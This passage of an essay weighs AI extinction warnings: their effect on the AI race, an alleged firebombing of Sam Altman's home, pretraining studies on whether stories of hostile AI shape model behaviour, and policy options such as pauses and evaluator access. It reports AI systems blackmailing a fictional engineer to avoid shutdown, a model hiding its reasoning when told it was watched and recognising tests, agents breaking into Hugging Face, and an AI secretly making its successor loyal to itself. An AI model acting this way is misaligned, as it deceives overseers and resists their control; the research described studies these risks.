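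There is stronger evidence that the warnings have encouraged people to race to build AI. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. The two men helped found OpenAI that December. Coxon says his former colleagues at Anthropic reason in much the same way.

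Fear of extinction produced this race only because Altman also believed that somebody would build the technology whatever he did. Someone who shares the fear but thinks governments could stop everyone has no reason to start a company. The harm therefore comes mainly from the claim that superintelligence is inevitable, which many people who don't predict extinction also believe.

### Why a motive doesn't settle the matter

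If every company that warns of extinction did so for the money, listeners should give those warnings less weight, but they shouldn't treat them as evidence of safety. For example, a listener might put the risk at 10% and think that a company would issue a warning with 90% probability if the danger were real and, because warnings are good for business, 80% if it were not. Hearing the warning should then raise the listener's estimate to only about 11%. If the company were equally likely to issue the warning in either case, the estimate should stay at 10%.

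Most of the dispute can't be settled by examining anyone's motives. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down guests' arguments on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. For existential risk, they compared more than 9,000 pairs of opposing arguments. The two sides disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and much less about current facts or values.

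Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.99%, while the AI scientist Yann LeCun thinks the danger is overstated. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree on what AI can do now. They disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Proof that LeCun was protecting his career and Yampolskiy was promoting his books would not settle either question.

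Koçak and her colleagues studied only what people said on one podcast and make no claims about why anyone said it. People may have private reasons that differ from the ones they give. But listeners can check only the stated reasons, which are enough to judge an argument.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. It set fire to the gate and hurt no one. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* reports that federal prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, who they say travelled from Texas. They allege he went to OpenAI's headquarters after the attack, tried to break in, and told security staff he meant to burn down the building and "kill anyone inside". Police arrested him there and recovered kerosene and a lighter.

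According to prosecutors, Moreno-Gama was carrying a document that opposed AI, named technology leaders and referred to "our impending extinction". Its author wrote that anyone who advocates killing must "lead by example". The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026) describes an essay, *A Eulogy for Man*, that Moreno-Gama had published online. In it he compared the arrival of superior AI to the conquest and genocide that often followed when a more advanced civilisation met a weaker one. He blamed "a few insecure men at the top" and praised the warrior willing to kill as well as die for his ideas.

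The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's house may have been influenced as much by his mental health as by what he had read. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman House Attack Case* (2026) reports that his public defender said the incident happened during a mental health crisis, and his parents said he had recently had one. California has also charged him with two counts of attempted murder. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that in July a judge set the date of his preliminary hearing. Two days after the fire, someone in a passing car fired a gun near the house. Police arrested two people but released them without charge, and had not established any connection between the two incidents.

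Moreno-Gama had belonged to the online forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the development of advanced AI. In December he wrote there that "we are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that the group would ban anyone who called for violence. PauseAI removed him after the attack. Altman asked people not to use violence and published a photograph of his family, hoping to discourage it. He also accepted that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", according to IBTimes UK's *Suspect Who Threw Molotov at Sam Altman's Mansion Motivated By Anti-AI Stance*.

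If the allegations are true, extinction warnings were at least one of this man's reasons for what he did. A single case can't show how often that happens. A great many people have heard that AI might kill everyone, yet violence linked to opposition to AI is still rare, according to IBTimes UK. But someone who is certain that a few named people are about to kill everyone he loves may come to see attacking them as self-defence.

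Conditional warnings, like prophecies, may encourage violence. Although the essay sounds fatalistic when it says that the choice "has already been made for us", a man who believed nothing could change the outcome would have had no purpose in attacking Altman. A warning that everyone will die unless somebody stops the companies could appeal even more strongly to a violent reader. Wording alone can't prevent this, so warners also need to say plainly which methods they reject, as PauseAI's moderator did. They also have a practical reason to do this, because burning down one chief executive's house would leave every other company building AI and make a peaceful ban harder to argue for.

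There is less evidence about despair. Véliz's worry about paralysis is plausible, but the message test by Trippenbach and his colleagues can't confirm it, because they did not compare a message that extinction is coming with one that people can still prevent it. Researchers could make that comparison quite cheaply by showing each message to a random half of a large group, then counting how many people in each half write to a politician.

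### Can texts about hostile AI make AI hostile?

A self-fulfilling prediction normally comes true because people believe it and act on it. A prediction about AI could also become self-fulfilling through the data used to train language models. Developers train these models to predict the next words in a large part of what people have written, including a great deal about AI that lies, seizes power and resists shutdown. When a developer gives a model the role of an AI assistant, the model has to infer how such a character would behave, and it may draw on novels, films and the warnings of AI researchers.

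Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained four versions of a language model from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each version had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which made it far smaller than the leading models. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI and of hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. For the other two, they added invented articles, stories and papers, about 1% of the total, that showed AI behaving badly in one case and well in the other when the stakes were high.

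The researchers then gave the models thousands of situations, each with two possible actions. In one, which Claude wrote from a passage in *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' aims or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own aims. The researchers had written training documents about situations similar to those in one set of questions, but not to those in the other set, which was drawn from textbooks.

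| What the model learned from | Bad choices, situations covered by the added documents | Bad choices, new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The rise from 45% to 51% is the direct evidence that texts about hostile AI do harm, and it is weak. A model that guessed would choose the bad action half the time, so 51% looks more like random choice than a preference for bad actions. The added documents also made no difference in new situations. Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, but the researchers removed neutral and favourable discussion too, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing the warnings. Examples of good behaviour had the largest effect, cutting bad choices by about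 four-fifths or more (last row).

Developers then train a raw model further to turn it into an assistant. After Tice and colleagues did this and instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still made the bad choice 34% of the time and the one trained on good examples 9%. Surprisingly, the model that had read about badly behaved AI now did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to correct with later training if a model has already learned to recognise it. But some models that read such texts only near the end of their first training stayed worse even after the later training.

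Choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world, and these models were too weak to carry out a complicated deception. The researchers had the resources to train each version only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The models' further training was also simpler than what leading companies use.

Anthropic has studied the same problem in a much larger model. In tests in 2025, Claude sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company now believes that this behaviour originally came from internet text that "portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind this statement. Its co-authors included Hubinger and Marks,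 who both warned of extinction four months later.

Kutasov and his colleagues think Claude's safety training focused on conversation and didn't prepare it to act on its own, so in an unfamiliar situation it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text about how AI behaves. To test this, they trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AI behaving admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate test, a model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests it was partly acting out a character.

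This shows that good stories help, but they might have helped even if bad stories didn't cause the blackmail. The researchers inferred that science fiction played a role and did not test this by removing the fiction. They also reduced misbehaviour almost to zero by a different method, training the model on conversations in which it advised people about their own ethical dilemmas.

Even if texts about hostile AI do some harm, asking people to stop publishing warnings would be a poor remedy. Decades of science fiction would still be online, and researchers need to discuss dangers in order to fix them. Developers can do more by adding examples of AI behaving well to the training data, and they can do this without restarting training. When Tice and colleagues added such examples only in the last 1% of a model's initial training, the finished assistant made the bad choice 15% of the time, compared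 with 13% when they included them from the beginning.

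## How should one act on a warning that cannot be confirmed?

A common way to decide about an uncertain danger is to multiply the size of the loss by its probability, which gives the expected loss. A precaution is worth taking if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. With 8.3 billion people alive, a policy that halved a 10% risk of extinction would save 415 million lives in expectation. Halving a 0.4% risk, about what the superforecasters estimated, would save 16.6 million. That is slightly more than the number of people the World Health Organization estimates the Covid-19 pandemic killed in 2020 and 2021.

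Both numbers are so large that people who disagree 25-fold about the risk could still agree to pay a great deal for the policy. But they would first have to agree that it halves the risk. It might instead raise the risk by half, if it stopped only the careful developers. If those two outcomes were equally likely, the expected number of lives saved would be zero, whether the risk was 10% or 0.4%. People would therefore need to debate what each policy would do and what it would cost.

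### The price of delay

The main drawback of slowing AI down is that its benefits arrive later. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI a policy delays would prevent 6 million deaths a year, roughly a tenth of the total. The table shows how much of the risk of extinction the policy would have to remove to save as many lives as are lost to the delay.

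| Policy | Lives lost through delay | Share of the risk it must remove, if the risk is 10% | The same, if the risk is 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single 90-day wait | 1.5 million | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| A two-year slowdown | 12 million | 1.4% | 36% |
| A ten-year halt | 60 million | 7% | More than all of it |

If the chance that AI ends humanity is 10%, even a ten-year halt is justified if it removes a fourteenth of the risk. If the chance is 0.4%, the halt isn't justified even if it removes the risk completely, because 0.4% of humanity is only 33 million expected deaths. The short wait is a good choice on both estimates, so the unreliability of the probabilities hardly affects the case for it, though it matters a great deal for the ten-year halt.

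The 6 million is a guess, and it could be several times too high or too low. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could keep using today's, which she thinks could still transform science and medicine. If she is right, a halt would do less harm than the table suggests.

### Pascal's mugging

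The table counts only people alive now, and counting future generations changes the result. In 2013 Bostrom estimated that Earth could support at least ten million billion future lives. On that figure, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred times as much as saving a million people.

Reasoning like this can justify almost anything. Yudkowsky, who himself warns that AI will end humanity, named the problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with something worth far more. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the reward until even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify handing over the wallet.

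Philosophers haven't agreed on a solution, but the case for a short delay doesn't depend on one, because it holds at a probability of 0.4% even if we count only people already born. The objection, like the comparison with Pascal's wager, applies only to people who would act on a tiny probability, such as one in a billion.

At such tiny probabilities, the opposite story is also just as easy to tell. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and noticing how much more plausible it sounds. AI might design a universal vaccine or help to deflect an asteroid, so a ban could itself cause extinction. If the danger from AI were one in a billion, nobody could say whether a ban would raise or lower the total risk. If it were 10%, the argument would be much weaker, because the risk of extinction from asteroids and natural pandemics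 in the next few decades is far lower than that. Governments could also ban general-purpose systems and still allow ones that design vaccines, which is roughly what Soares proposes.

### Precaution has victims too

Under the precautionary principle, people shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before acting to prevent serious or irreversible damage. Governments adopted a version of it at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the principle is paralysing, because every course of action, including the precaution itself, might do serious harm. For example, a regulator who delays a new drug protects some patients from its side effects, but others die without it.

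Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen making the most extreme form of the argument against delay: "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." Amodei has a personal reason to agree, since Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, but he still wants to slow down. Andreessen is wrong to say "any", because a delay that prevented one engineered pandemic could save more lives than were lost by waiting.

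Sunstein showed that precaution is not automatically the safe choice. His criticism does not apply to precautions whose benefits people have weighed against their drawbacks, and he himself favoured special measures against catastrophes of unknown probability.

Jonas's rule that decisions should give the bad prognosis priority over the good one is closely related to the precautionary principle. Dinneen writes that scholars generally credit Jonas with the principle's theoretical foundation, although he never mentioned it by name. The rule works fairly well when only one of the possible losses is irreversible. Extinction would be permanent, whereas a cure found ten years late would still help later generations, although many patients would have died in the meantime.

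Jonas's rule fails when both courses could end in an irreversible loss. Suppose the United States is deciding whether to unilaterally and permanently stop building advanced AI. If it continues, there is an 80% chance that an American company builds a superintelligence first, and a 5% chance that this superintelligence kills everyone. There is a 20% chance that a less careful rival builds one first, and a 10% chance that the rival's kills everyone. The total risk is 4% + 2% = 6%. If the United States stops and the rival is certain to build one, the risk is 10%. Both courses have a terrible prognosis, so the rule forbids both and gives no way to choose between them.

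With these invented numbers, stopping alone reduces the risk only if it also lowers the rival's chance of building a superintelligence to below 60%. Whether it would do so depends on diplomacy and the rival's own fears, and can't be settled by imagining the worst. The choice is harder still because a permanent dictatorship would also be irreversible, and could result from losing the race or from the police powers needed to enforce a ban.

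### Reasons that citizens can accept

A government might not have the right to act even on a good calculation of the risk. In their essay on extinction probabilities, Narayanan and Kapoor say that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They think a government most needs to justify a policy when the policy is a heavy burden and falls much harder on some people than others. Their example, in AI as Normal Technology, is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and adapt. The people and companies who benefit from these models would have to give them up because of a danger that nobody has demonstrated to them.

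But the belief that AI is safe enough to build is also controversial. If a company is wrong about it, people who never accepted the risk die along with those who did. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle favours developers only if we start from the developers' freedom to build. Someone living near a proposed nuclear reactor would start from their own safety.

The principle is more useful for choosing between policies than for deciding whether to have one. A government can cite the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a reason to make companies report serious incidents, and citizens can accept that reason whatever they think about extinction. The government would need to persuade them of far more before it shut down a whole field of research.

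### Four responses

The main proposals depend on quite different beliefs about AI.

| Response | Belief it requires | Cost if the warning is false | Cost if the warning is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | A superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and governments can prevent one | Years of lost benefits, and inspectors with great power and nothing to prevent | The same, if the halt holds; if it doesn't, the least careful developers may build first |
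| Slower pace with outside evaluators | Developers can use the extra time to make AI safe, and outsiders can tell whether they have | Months or a few years of delay | Everyone may die if alignment needs much longer |
| Commitments triggered by capabilities | Tests reveal dangerous abilities in time, and companies keep their promises | Testing and some unnecessary safeguards | Everyone may die if a model hides its abilities or a company relaxes its rules |
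| Resilience | Societies can absorb and repair the harm AI does | Very little, because it also protects against other disasters | Some routes to extinction become harder, but a superintelligence might find others |

Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international halt to stop the race between developers, which Soares sees as the main driver of the danger, according to IBTimes UK. Their book suggests that nobody should be allowed to own more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. A halt might therefore need a lot of inspection, which is a small burden if you share their near-certainty that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

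Strict controls on AI would do serious harm if the warnings behind them are wrong. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a ban on superintelligence with 20-year prison sentences for people who work on it. The technologist Ramez Naam, who wants many competing AI systems, writes in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that such controls are themselves "a risk factor for totalitarianism or concentration of power".

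Governments aren't close to agreeing on even a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes how President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. The US and Chinese governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but falls far short of inspecting each other's data centres.

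In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable." Treaties could answer only the first objection. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. The request is fair because readers can't otherwise tell whether Amodei's real objection is about China or about pausing at all.

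Amodei's alternative, published in September 2026, would slow AI progress in three steps while training continues. First, outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, as supervisors do in banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

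He thinks a pause would have been pointless in 2023 because the models of that time could have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers have something to study, and he believes an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk". He doesn't show how he reached that conclusion. On the illustrative figures above, a two-year slowdown needs to remove 1.4% of a 10% risk to be worthwhile, but 36% of a 0.4% risk, so someone with a low estimate of the risk needs much better evidence that the time would help.

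In November he added a more precise proposal. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. The wait would help most in scenarios where AI advances fastest. Without it, new models could start developing their successors immediately, and several generations might appear before anyone had examined the first. With a 90-day wait, people would do the research alongside models that evaluators had already had three months to test.

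The evaluators also need enough access. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. Mowshowitz praises the commitment but says the companies haven't fully kept it, partly to protect trade secrets. He also worries that a company could easily write a risk report that satisfies the law but tells the public little. These are reasons to give evaluators legal powers, which Amodei now supports. His company is delaying its next model by at least six weeks, but the delay is voluntary, and he describes such measures as experiments.

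**Commitments triggered by capabilities.** Many companies prefer to promise safeguards in advance and introduce them when a model becomes dangerous enough to need them. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires additional safeguards as models reach specified thresholds. This approach is attractive because people who disagree about the future can agree on what to do if a model shows a particular ability, and the expensive safeguards never take effect if AI progress stalls.

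But somebody has to measure the ability correctly. Rodriguez reports that testers found OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When they told it that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers said they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. METR's doubts about whether Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for automated research show that a company and its evaluators can disagree even after seeing much of the same evidence.

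Competition can also weaken such a promise. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI's 2025 safety framework says the company may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That exception makes the promise least reliable when competition is most intense. A law that applied the same thresholds to every company would remove this reason for relaxing them, but legislators would still have to choose the thresholds, and Diario TI notes that Amodei's proposal gives no values for them.

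Narayanan and Kapoor want societies to build resilience by preparing for many kinds of damage, whether or not AI causes it. Their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, warns that drastic measures to control a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They don't rely on slow adoption to prevent misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for others to adopt AI.

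The autumn 2026 essay *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, by Narayanan and Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, argues that the extinction warnings are sincere but wrong, and that they harm the cause of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless agree with the people giving these warnings that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. A 2019 report convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, but governments never carried out most of those recommendations.

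Spending $1 to $2 per person worldwide would come to about $8 billion to $17 billion a year. If that money halved a 1% yearly chance of a pandemic killing 65 million people, it would save an expected 325,000 lives a year, at roughly $26,000 to $51,000 each. Rich countries routinely spend far more to prevent a single death. So the spending is worthwhile even if AI never threatens anyone, and it would also make it harder to cause human extinction through disease.

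Narayanan and Kapoor take the danger to computer networks just as seriously. They note that the insurance market Lloyd's won't cover severe cyberattacks backed by states. They also think Amodei's fear that a swarm of agents could take over the whole internet deserves study, though they find his wording exaggerated. Governments that neglect such defences may later have to take harsher and less effective measures, according to AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

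Resilience is the weakest of the four responses if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. Vaccine factories and backup power stations help against a disaster that does its damage and then stops, but a superintelligence could look for weaknesses the defenders had missed. Narayanan and Kapoor accept expected-loss reasoning about pandemics but reject it for extinction by AI. That is a reasonable judgment about the evidence, but their policy would leave people badly exposed if the judgment were wrong.

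### What is worth doing at both 10% and 0.4%

Pandemic preparation and stronger computer security would be worth their cost even if AI posed no risk of ending humanity. Outside evaluators and compulsory incident reports probably would be too. They cost little compared with training a large model, and they could catch the next Hugging Face attack as well as something worse. Evaluators would also produce evidence, which might eventually bring the 10% and 0.4% estimates closer together.

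In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argue that the United States should prepare now for a slowdown it may never need. They recommend "low-regret" measures, which do little harm if the danger proves exaggerated. If it takes two years to develop ways of checking what foreign data centres are doing, for example, and clear signs of danger appear only one year ahead, a government that waits for the signs will have no way to verify a treaty when the danger arrives.

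A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days also looks worthwhile on both estimates, though less clearly. One wait causes little delay, but ten could add up to two years or more, and someone who puts the risk at 0.4% should want evidence that the early waits had uncovered real problems.

Someone who puts the risk at 0.4% should reject a ten-year international halt unless they give great weight to future generations or expect AI's benefits to be small. Someone who puts it at 10% should support the halt if it would work, and should be trying to make it workable. On either estimate, a country that stops alone gains little if its rivals continue. Relying on voluntary promises alone doesn't make sense on either estimate, because companies can drop them when they become expensive.

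### What a responsible warning should state

A warner who has stated a condition, a mechanism, a date and a remedy has made a claim that others can check. To help them decide what to do, the warner also has to say which outcome the probability is for, how much the remedy would reduce it, and what the remedy would cost. A good warning might read like this, with invented numbers:

"If companies keep using new models to design their successors without outside checks, I think there is a 10% chance that people permanently lose control of AI by 2036, and a 3% chance that everyone dies as a result. A 90-day wait before each new model works on the next would cut both risks by about a fifth, and would delay some new medicines by months. I would halve my estimates if today's safety fixes still worked on the next three generations of models. I own shares in an AI company."

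The reasons for each number would have to follow, and might fill a book. But even from these few sentences, a reader could reject the 3% figure and still accept the wait.

Warners disagree about how alarming they should sound. Amodei has criticised people who call for extreme action "without having the evidence that would justify them". Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, replies that Amodei is in effect telling people not to speak too plainly about a technology that might kill everyone. Both are right, because a person who expects deaths should say so, and the evidence has to support the proposed action as well as the fear. A warner can satisfy both, as the sample warning does by speaking plainly about death and proposing a 90-day wait.

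Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* advises people who hear such warnings to examine the actual routes to catastrophe and the assumptions behind the numbers. Its writers, who have spent much of their careers disputing environmental predictions of doom, find that the necessary measures are usually more familiar than either side suggests. Listeners should also ask who would pay for the proposed remedy and who would profit from it. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while its chief executive called for a slower pace.

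A quick test of a proposal is to divide the warner's probability of extinction by 25, the ratio of 10% to 0.4%, and see whether the proposal still makes sense. If it does, the listener can support it without settling the argument about extinction. Otherwise, the listener needs to know why the higher number is right and what would show that it was wrong. Lawfare quotes Amodei as saying that an honest search for evidence of danger "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger".

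Listeners should also ask sceptics what evidence would change their minds. Naam says he would change his mind about spreading AI widely if he really believed that a model by itself "could pose a material extinction risk". He names the belief that would move him, but a listener should go on to ask what he would have to see to believe it.
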